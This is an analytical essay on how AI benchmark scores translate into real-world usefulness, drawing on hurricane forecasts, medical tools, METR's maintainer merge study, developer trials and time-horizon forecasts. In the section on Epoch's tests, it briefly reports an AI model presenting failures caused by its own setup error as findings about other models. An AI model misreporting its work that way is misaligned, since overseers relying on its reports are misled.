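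In the 2025 season, Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). It also beat the official forecasts of storm strength at most time ranges (Local 10, *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, 2026). In the 2026 season up to September 6, its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones, and its strength forecasts were about as good (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). The model was trained on decades of past weather, and its skill carried over to storms that formed after its training.

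One reason is that the test measures performance on the job itself. The center scores a forecast by the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions, which is what forecasters need to know. It uses real storms and the data available at the time. The scoring also accounts for delays. One run of the main US physics-based model finishes about an hour after the official forecast goes out, so the center scores an adjusted version of an earlier run that its forecasters could have used. A similar hospital benchmark would penalise a system for slow uploads.

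Outcomes also arrive within five days, so developers and users soon learn about errors, and a hurricane's path can be established without the disputes that billing codes cause. No user affects the model's score, because the model receives measurements of the atmosphere, whereas the Oxford chatbots received a volunteer's account of a headache.

People have to interpret a weather forecast and act on it before it can save lives. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts jumped around from one run to the next. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track faster and more steadily. Officials who have to order an evacuation need that steadiness. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer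 Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that experts must still interpret the models and explain the risk to the public. A prediction of how many lives AI models will save therefore has to account for how people use the track forecasts, as well as how accurate those forecasts are.

Even here, success on one measure did not guarantee success on another. Weather agencies measure a forecast's skill by how much smaller its error is, in percent, than that of a simple baseline built from past storms. The European weather centre's AI model showed great promise on storm tracks in 2025, but its skill on storm strength was negative, meaning it did worse than the baseline. DeepMind's model did well on both.

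### The failures people hear about

Journalists and researchers have good reasons to write about systems that fail in use, so the famous cases are a biased sample of all deployments. The Thai clinics made headlines in April 2020 as an example of AI failing in real life. By then, Raumviboonsuk and colleagues had already finished screening patients for a study in which the system matched specialists, but their paper came out two years later and never became the standard example.

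The sepsis case is similar. Michigan's AUC of 0.63 is the best-known result for Epic's first model, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests that ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. When Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the first model alongside the new one at four health systems, the first model scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The 0.84 is slightly higher than anything Epic had claimed, although the studies defined sepsis differently.

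Failures can also be underreported. Hospitals commonly install prediction tools without testing them on their own patients, so some failures are never discovered, and companies prefer to publicise successes. Nobody knows the average gap between laboratory and field performance across all deployments. The published collapses in performance are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they can't be used to reliably estimate how often it does.

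### Gaps that close without a better model

Forecasters who oppose large discounts have a strong argument that much of the gap in cases like these comes from how people deployed the system, which they can change without waiting for a better model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team in Thailand changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records. Patients then no longer had to travel automatically because of a dark photograph. The European weather centre found in August 2026 that a simple correction to its AI model's output, with no change to the underlying model, would have cut the 2025 errors in storm strength to a third.

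Giving the system more of the work can also help. When models solve written biology problems better alone than with a novice, the novice can hand over the whole problem. But users can't hand over tasks like pipetting or describing their own headache.

Such repairs do not close some parts of the gap. Hospitals can silence repeated sepsis alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. Everyone in the novice trial had received four hours of training in using AI, which evidently did not solve the problem. Epic's second model did close most of the gap in AUC, but the model was new and all four health systems had also tuned it locally, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from deployment alone.

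The other half of the reply is that field trials are slow, and AI changes while researchers run them and write them up:

| Field test | Period studied | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Eye screening in Thailand | December 2018 to March 2020 | 2022 |
| Epic's first sepsis model | December 2018 to October 2019 | 2021 |
| Epic's second sepsis model | August 2023 to March 2025 | February 2026 |
| Chatbots and the public | late 2024 | February 2026 |
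| Novices in the laboratory | June to August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Hurricane tracks, 2026 | season up to September 6 | September 10, 2026 |

The Oxford results were more than a year old when they were published. Time horizons would have grown about fourfold in the meantime at the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated for software tasks. Medical advice may not improve at that rate, but a forecaster can't treat the 35% as a measurement of current chatbots.

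How outdated a result becomes depends on what caused the gap. Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory, points out that the chatbots' medical knowledge was already so good that it had little room to improve. A newer model that only knows more medicine would therefore change little, but one that asks about the onset of a headache before answering could change a great deal. In the novice trial, wrong DNA sequences, unlike clumsy hands, are the kind of error that better models remove, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer of them. An old field trial is therefore more useful for identifying the obstacle than for setting the size of a discount.

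### When to count the gap

Whether to subtract the gap depends first on what is being forecast. The right figure is 95% for whether chatbots in late 2024 knew enough to diagnose common conditions, and 35% for how well the public diagnosed themselves with those chatbots. It would be a mistake to lower the 95% because volunteers described their symptoms badly.

A forecast of future use also depends on who could remove the obstacle, and by when. A clinic can buy a lamp or a faster internet connection within months, so poor photographs should reduce a forecast for next year much more than one for five years ahead. Sepsis, however, will still be rare in five years, and its rarity will still cause false alarms unless the model becomes much better at ruling out healthy patients. Old systems can also stay in use after a fix is available. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were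 still using Epic's first sepsis model, three years after the company had released the second.

Forecasters who want to predict adoption or benefit should compare the field result with what people do now, because the gap between field and laboratory scores doesn't show whether a system beats the alternative. Thai patients had been waiting up to ten weeks for specialists who, in the later study, missed 15% of the cases that threatened sight. A tool that loses a fifth of its images can still be a large improvement on that. In the Oxford study, however, volunteers with search engines did better than those with chatbots. A figure such as the second sepsis model's 0.82 at Michigan already comes from the field, so it needs no further discount.

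Misuse is the hardest case. A government that wants to know whether mid-2025 models could turn untrained people into competent laboratory workers should count the whole gap between benchmark and laboratory performance, because the novices' difficulties are what it wants to measure. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. A trained biologist would catch many of the errors that defeated the novices, and later tools may make fewer of them, so a discount taken from this trial would greatly understate the risk from either.

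## From passing tests to useful software

Software provides the most direct measurements of the lab-to-field gap, because the same code can be run against a benchmark's tests and reviewed by a project's maintainers. Maintainers read each proposed change, or patch, and either merge it into the main code or ask for improvements. The share of test-passing patches that they would merge is a conversion factor, meaning the share of benchmark successes that also meet a real-world standard. With a factor of 50%, a benchmark score of 60% becomes a forecast that maintainers would merge 30% of the model's patches.

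### METR's merge study

In March 2026, METR published a study that measured this for SWE-bench Verified, where a program grades each patch by running tests from the original human fix. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (software testing). They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the models passed the tests about as often on those 95 as on the whole benchmark.

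The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review patches for these projects. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI, although they could have recognised some by their style. They reviewed the patches in rounds, with no more than one solution to each task per round, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient when they saw a task again. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge.

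The setup differed from normal practice in two ways. Projects usually run automatic checks on every new patch. METR couldn't do this on old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. The agents' instructions had not covered writing proper tests, so METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which favoured the AI patches.

Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and used the other 31 patches, which covered 27 tasks, to check this assumption. A valid patch had failed the tests on only one of those tasks.

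### Comparing AI patches with human ones

Maintainers sometimes reject good work, partly because they disagree about matters of taste. To measure how often, METR had maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, chosen at random, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%, though they rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%, meaning that they accepted its patches half as often as human-written ones.

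Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the shortfall was 34.9 points. A forecaster can recover the underlying averages from these two figures. If $G$ is the average benchmark score and $M$ the average share of patches that maintainers accepted, then

$$G - M = 34.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad G - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

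which gives $M$ ≈ 22.7 and $G$ ≈ 57.6. About 58% of the patches passed the tests, and maintainers accepted about 23%. The conversion factor is therefore 22.7/57.6, or 39%, for outright acceptance. Relative to human patches it is 58%. METR's own summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment.

The adjustment is a special case of the Rogan and Gladen formula. It treats the 32% of human patches that maintainers turned down as good work wrongly rejected, and it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 5% of bad patches, the adjusted factor would fall only from 58% to 55%. The small number of human patches matters more. With only 47, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the factor between 72% and 48%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

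Overly strict tests may also have exaggerated the shortfall. OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in 16% of the benchmark's tasks, mostly tests that reject good work. METR found such tests in only one of 27 tasks, but it had not chosen those patches at random, and the sample is too small to rule out a rate of nearly one in five. If maintainers would have accepted a fifth of the patches that failed the tests, the adjusted shortfall would be about 12 points instead of 24.

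Memorised answers could cause the opposite error. A maintainer would probably like a patch that a model reproduced from memory of the original fix, so a factor measured on old public tasks may be too generous for new work.

### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests:

- Core functionality: the patch did not solve the reported problem, or had bugs.
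- Damage elsewhere: the patch solved the problem but broke other code in the project.
- Code quality: the patch was wordy, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

These reasons affect a forecast differently. A patch that doesn't solve the problem is useless, and the benchmark's tests should have caught it. Poor style matters a lot in a library that hundreds of volunteers will edit for years, but much less in a script that one analyst will run twice. A forecaster should therefore use a higher conversion factor than METR's for the script.

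The mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without doing the core job. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on just three more tasks than Opus 4 (63 versus 60), and most of its improvement was in code quality, so a forecaster watching the benchmark would have missed most of that progress.

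GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, almost as many as Sonnet 4.5, but METR judged its code quality to be substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Time horizons show how much this matters. METR calculated each model's 50% horizon twice, from the tests and from the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | Horizon from tests | Horizon from maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
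| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The time horizon shrank by a factor of about 7 for Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. Horizons fall further than scores because success rates decline slowly as tasks get longer. If the stricter standard cuts a model's success rate from 66% to 33%, the horizon shortens about fourfold on a logistic curve with a slope of 1, and about sevenfold with a shallower slope of 0.7. Halving a time horizon because maintainers reject half the patches is therefore far too small a correction.

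The time horizons are rough estimates. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are short and similar in length, so METR had to extend the curves beyond the data. If it fitted them to the maintainers' raw decisions, as its description suggests, the estimates also reflect the maintainers' rejection of a third of human-written code.

The adjusted shortfall also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences could reflect individual reviewers' standards as much as the projects'.

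### One attempt, without feedback

METR's study compares AI first drafts with finished human work. Each agent submitted its work once and never saw the maintainer's comments. Human programmers usually revise their patches after review, and the 47 human patches were the final versions that projects merged. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

Revision could change the factor a great deal. In an invented example, maintainers accept 39% of passing patches at first, and the agent fixes half of the rejected patches after each round of comments. Acceptance then rises to 70% after one round and 85% after two. Each round takes a maintainer's time, so 85% acceptance after two rounds is less useful to a project than 85% at the first attempt. Still, forecasters should not apply a factor measured without supervision when predicting what a company will get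 from agents its staff supervise.

Many of the rejected patches were close to mergeable. When METR counted a passing patch as mergeable if maintainers rated it at least 80% of the way there, the unadjusted shortfall fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. METR thinks better prompts and other elicitation could probably fix many of the remaining problems, such as agents ignoring a project's standards.

It also lists narrower limits. The study used one benchmark and one type of agent software, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers may have recognised old human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the AI patches look worse by comparison. Maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code.

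### Eighteen harder tasks

An earlier METR review suggests a much lower factor, though it covers very few patches. In *Research Update*, published in August 2025, METR staff tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The human patches changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the merge study.

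The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, with a margin of 19 points either way. METR staff then read 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its core job.

Zero out of four doesn't show that the conversion factor is zero, because four rejections in a row would happen about one time in seven even if the real factor were the 39% from the merge study. The reviewers were also stricter than the maintainers in the later study, because they counted missing tests against the agent. The two projects are large and mature, with unusually high standards for documentation and testing.

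In the same review, METR also estimated how long it would take to make each patch mergeable, which is a more useful measure than acceptance. The average was 26 minutes for patches that passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a maintainer, and 42 minutes for all 15 patches, including those that failed. An agent whose patches always need repair could therefore still save a developer up to 36 minutes on a 78-minute task. The saving disappears if writing the prompt, waiting for the agent and reading its code take longer than that. METR describes its repair times as very rough, and the people who estimated them had not written the original patches.

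### Developers working with AI

METR ran controlled trials to find out whether AI saves developers time. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Developers and outside experts had expected a speed-up, partly because the best models could then complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. If we apply the 39% factor to those scores, maintainers would have accepted the models' work outright on 16% to 20% of tasks, which makes the result less surprising. The low acceptance rate doesn't explain why AI slowed developers down, since they could have ignored it. They must have spent more time on the agents' work than it saved them. They also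 knew their projects well, so they were much faster without AI than a newcomer would have been.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results, as METR (2026) reported them in February, were:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
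| Second trial, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

As uplift, these are factors of 0.84, 1.22 and 1.04. For the returning developers, the change looks like a large improvement in less than a year, but METR called the new data an unreliable signal. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit people who preferred working with AI.

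A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks AI speeds up most. One participant admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. For a developer with one such task and nine ordinary two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%, AI would cut the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If the developer left the big task out of the trial, METR would measure a saving of 10%.

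Developers who did submit tasks sometimes failed to finish those they had to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so their recorded hours no longer showed how long each task took. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its raw estimates of the speedup were probably too low. The trial cannot show how much too low they were. Developers' own estimates are no substitute, because METR found in the first trial that they can be quite unreliable.

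### Grading on whether a maintainer would merge

Some newer benchmarks are designed to apply the maintainer's standard directly. Cognition, which sells coding agents, launched FrontierCode in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge the code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, an agent works alone on a real problem from an open-source project. Hidden tests check the patch, and a grader applies criteria that a maintainer wrote for the task, including whether the patch breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

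Claude Fable 5's results show how much the standard matters. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) lists the coding scores Anthropic gave when it released the model in June. The model was also tested on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects to that standard, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out.

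| Benchmark | What a success requires | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the tests | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Passing the tests on larger tasks | 80.3% |
| FrontierCode Diamond | Passing tests and a maintainer's criteria | 29.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | Work a client would accept | 15.8% |

Each of these benchmarks has its own tasks, so dividing one score by another does not give a conversion factor. FrontierCode's scores are low partly because its problems are harder. Multiplying Fable 5's 95.5% by METR's adjusted factor of 58% gives 55%, nearly twice Fable 5's FrontierCode score. These figures don't show how much of that difference comes from the tasks and how much from the criteria.

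Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, again grading on whether a maintainer would merge the change. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported a score of 49.1%, the best in its comparison. Because the benchmark changed in between, the rise from 29.3% doesn't measure five months' progress.

A forecaster should not apply METR's factor to a FrontierCode score, which already includes the maintainer's judgement. But a maintainer may object to something that FrontierCode's written criteria leave out. Developers can also tune their models to criteria of this kind, as they did with tests. Epoch AI, which reviews other organisations' benchmarks, rated version 1.1 of FrontierCode "Not enough info".

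### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on jobs that its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

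In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would also apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that work at this level still fails, because Epoch would reject or revise all of it if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra allowed the models it was evaluating too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities, an error that someone would have had to catch before relying on the report.

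A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely finish the whole task. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65%, the model meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% it does so about 14% of the time, and at 93% about half the time. Real requirements are not independent, and some matter more than others. Still, usable work can stay rare through most of a model's improvement and then increase quickly.

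That has already happened to one of Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed the task from the test and partly automated that step in its own work. Removing it made sense for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it lowers later scores. A forecaster who tracks the average score over time should add such tasks back as successes.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for newer models. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Epoch's own work Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. A forecaster using a single formula to convert index scores into work quality would have predicted about the same work quality for both.

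An overall index hides differences between subjects, which may be part of the explanation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate figures for the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, partly because of a record score in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. But the two models tied on Epoch's work in October, so the subject scores alone don't predict the November gap. The October round also had only 11 tasks, so a few unusually good or bad attempts can move an average by several points.

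### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them in October without help, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that the 46% covers tasks that researchers chose to delegate and that would take a person two to four hours.

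The average combines tasks with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but on only 25% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If a team delegated equal numbers of the two kinds, its agents would succeed on 52% of tasks. If it delegated four checks for every coding task, the same agents would succeed on 68%. Part of the rise since March could therefore have come from researchers learning what to delegate. If they instead began to delegate harder work, the rise could understate the agents' progress.

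A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% time horizon of perhaps two to three hours in OpenAI's daily work. In the same month, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, roughly ten times as long. This ratio is only a rough indication of the gap, since the models and tasks differ, but it lies between the sevenfold and twentyfold reductions that METR found when work was graded by maintainers instead of by tests.

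The figure also depends on whether agents must work unaided. In OpenAI's September data, according to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that agents worked on for four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These assisted successes were useful to the researchers, but a forecast of full automation should not count them. Completing twice as many tasks also does not imply that research moves twice as fast. In its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

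### Choosing a conversion factor

The merge study supports a factor of about 0.4 for forecasting how many test-passing patches a mature open-source project would accept at the first attempt. A factor of about 0.6 is better for forecasting how AI patches compare with human ones. Both factors apply to SWE-bench Verified scores of models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The August review suggests the factor is lower for larger tasks, but four patches are too few to show how much lower.

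I would not expect either figure to hold for a model from late 2026.

 

A fixed factor also caps the forecast at a level that real performance can exceed. With a factor of 0.6, even a perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would give a forecast of only 60%, and Fable 5 already scores 95.5%, so the forecast could hardly rise further. Yet developers can keep improving code quality after the tests are saturated, as Anthropic did between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. For current models, a company's own records or a FrontierCode score is a better starting point than a discounted score from an old benchmark.

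The right discount also varies between models. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same test results but very different code quality, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly the same index score but a 17-point gap at work. An average discount would overrate one model in each pair and underrate the other. That error matters little in a forecast for the whole industry, but a company choosing between two models could pick the wrong one.

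A software company can measure its own factor with fairly little work. It can take a random sample of AI patches that passed its tests, mix in some human patches, and have its usual reviewers judge them without knowing which are which. If the true factor is near 0.4, the estimate would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points with 50 AI patches and about 7 with 200. The company should also record how long each rejected patch takes to repair, because a patch that needs five more minutes of work lowers the factor as much as one that needs a complete rewrite.

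## Does the gap delay a forecast or change its trend?

A conversion factor measured on this year's patches corrects this year's scores, but most forecasts are about future models, so the forecaster also has to predict how the gap will change as scores rise. If the gap stays the same size, real-world ability reaches each level later than the benchmark suggests but grows just as fast. If the gap widens, ability also grows more slowly, and a milestone that looks two years away may be more than five years away.

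A level discount suits a constant gap because it lowers every score by the same factor without changing the growth rate. A trend discount lowers the growth rate.

### What each discount does to a date

Suppose the benchmark time horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $D$ months, and horizons in the field are $k$ times shorter. The field horizon after $t$ months is $H_0 2^{t/D}/k$, and it reaches a milestone $M$ when

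$$t = D\log_2\frac{M}{H_0} + D\log_2 k$$

The first term is the wait without a discount, and the second is the delay the discount adds, which is the same for every milestone. A tenfold discount removes 3.3 doublings. That delays each milestone by 12 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026, and by 23 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. A level discount therefore delays a forecast less when AI improves faster.

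A trend discount replaces $D$ with a longer doubling time for the field. Every remaining doubling then takes longer, so distant milestones slip further than near ones. The table starts from 27 hours, the longest horizon METR reported for public models in November 2026, and gives the wait for a month and for a year of human work:

| Correction | 167 hours (a month) | 2,000 hours (a year) |
|---|---|---|
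| None | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| Tenfold level discount | 21 months | 34 months |
| Field doubling time of 7 months | 18 months | 43 months |
| Both | 42 months | 67 months |

The forecast date for a month of work moves from about September 2027 to September 2028 with the tenfold level discount, and to May 2030 if the trend is also slower. With these numbers, the slower trend alone causes a longer delay than the discount alone for any milestone beyond about 310 hours, or two months of work.

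A forecaster who applies both should check how fast the gap would then grow. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and field horizons every seven, the gap doubles every 7.4 months. It would grow from tenfold now to about 490-fold by May 2030, when models would handle 41-year tasks on the benchmark but only month-long tasks in the field.

Extending the same assumption backwards implies that the gap was zero in about November 2024 and that earlier models did better in the field than on tests. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, already did worse with METR's maintainers than with the automatic tests. The forecaster can avoid this problem by assuming the slowdown began at some later date, but must then explain why it began.

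### The argument for slowing the trend

The case for a trend discount rests on four premises:

1. Benchmark scores overstate what models can do in the field.
2. The overstatement will persist in future models.
3. It will grow as scores rise.
4. No better data exist, so forecasters have to correct the benchmark trend instead of extending one measured in the field.

Few people dispute that scores overstate usefulness on average, although strict tests can make them too low.

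Whether a benchmark keeps overstating real-world capability depends on the cause. More training data largely fixed BERT's failure on the HANS sentences, but sepsis alerts will keep producing false alarms because sepsis is rare. If the overstatement doesn't grow, it justifies lowering the forecast's level but not its growth rate, even if it lasts for decades.

The most important premise is therefore that the gap is growing. One reason to believe it is that developers choose training data that resembles well-known benchmarks, so each year's gain may contain less general ability than the last. Models may also master the tidy parts of a job first, which are the parts benchmarks test. But constant grading errors shrink measured gains, and correcting for shortcuts made Google's progress on visual benchmarks look faster.

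Almost no better data existed until 2026. Companies have since begun to publish records of how AI performs in their own work, but these records cover only months.

### Collecting ImageNet again

Researchers can test whether a gap grows by rebuilding an old benchmark and running both old and new models on it. ImageNet measures how accurately a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories by their main object. By 2018, developers had spent years choosing between models by their accuracy on the same test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

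The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older models did. If overuse of the old images had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. AlexNet, the model that made ImageNet famous in 2012, fell from 56.5% on the old images to 44.0% on the new ones. PNASNet, one of the best models in the study, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Progress between the two was 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones, so a forecaster who had slowed the trend to allow for overuse would have been wrong.

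*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that much of the drop came from noise in the crowd workers' judgements, which had made the new photographs harder than intended. Correcting for this reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 3.6.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same regularity more widely. It compared many models' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on data from a different source, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from other cameras. After a rescaling similar to log-odds, the results usually fell close to a straight line, so a model's score on the familiar data predicted its lower score on the new data.

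Accuracy did not follow the line on some artificially distorted images or on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for tumours. On Camelyon17, models with nearly equal accuracy at the original hospitals differed widely at a new one. Changing how models are trained can also move them off the line. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the internet, did better on several unfamiliar datasets than the line for ordinary ImageNet models predicted.

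These results are good evidence that overuse of a test need not slow real progress. They are weaker evidence about jobs, because each comparison was between two image-labelling tests. The exceptions are also a reason for caution about current AI, because developers have changed how they train models since 2024.

### Messier tasks and other subjects

METR looked for a widening gap within its own task suite. Kwa and colleagues scored each task of a minute or longer on 16 signs of messy work, such as limited resources, changing conditions and mistakes the agent can't undo, then compared the messier half of the tasks with the cleaner half.

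No model completed more than 30% of the tasks in the messier half. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been METR's main result, because messy tasks are closer to a software engineer's real work. That supports discounting the level of capability. But success rates rose at a similar pace in both halves, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was levelling off.

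Even the messier half of the tasks was fairly tidy. The average task showed about 3 of the 16 signs of messiness and none showed more than 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would show between 9 and 15. The result therefore provides no direct evidence about the messiest work, and a forecaster has to assume that the parallel trends continue.

METR also applied its method to other subjects in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, as METR confirms in its note on the limits of time horizons. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. If both software and computer-use horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, computer use would be 19 to 24 months behind software.

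Self-driving was an exception, as Tesla's system improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year, a doubling time of 20 months. A forecaster who assumed that AI improves as fast in every field as it does in software would have been far too optimistic about cars, even after discounting the level of capability heavily.

METR's 80% horizons have grown about as fast as its 50% horizons, but this partly reflects the choice of curve. The fitted curve has just two parameters, so it can't estimate the two horizons separately. The similar growth rates are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that demanding more reliability only delays a forecast.

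### Errors in the human times

Kwa and colleagues argued that their forecast would still matter even if the measured horizons were wrong by a factor of ten. An error of that size would leave the doubling time unchanged if it affected all tasks equally. Witkin objects that the error probably varies between tasks. Most of METR's testers were not specialists in the tasks they attempted. A specialist might be no faster at a one-minute task but ten times as fast at a day-long one. Correcting for this would reduce the estimated lengths of long tasks the most, which would slow the trend.

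The size of this effect depends on the range of task lengths. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks but ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between, then the true range is only 10 doublings. A seven-month doubling time becomes 9.3 months, which is a real but modest discount to the trend for such a large error.

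Recent growth is much more sensitive to errors in task times. Between early and late 2025, the longest measured horizon rose from about one hour to nearly five, or 2.3 doublings. If the human times for the longest tasks were double their true values, only 1.3 doublings would remain and the doubling time would be about three-quarters longer. The METR note reports a similar concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, that METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times.

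ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports discounting the level of capability rather than its trend, because errors in the human times barely changed the doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, the possible 2.3-fold error in the horizons equals about four months of progress. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest.

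ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need, and the true trend would be faster than METR's. This bias would run in the opposite direction to the one Witkin describes.

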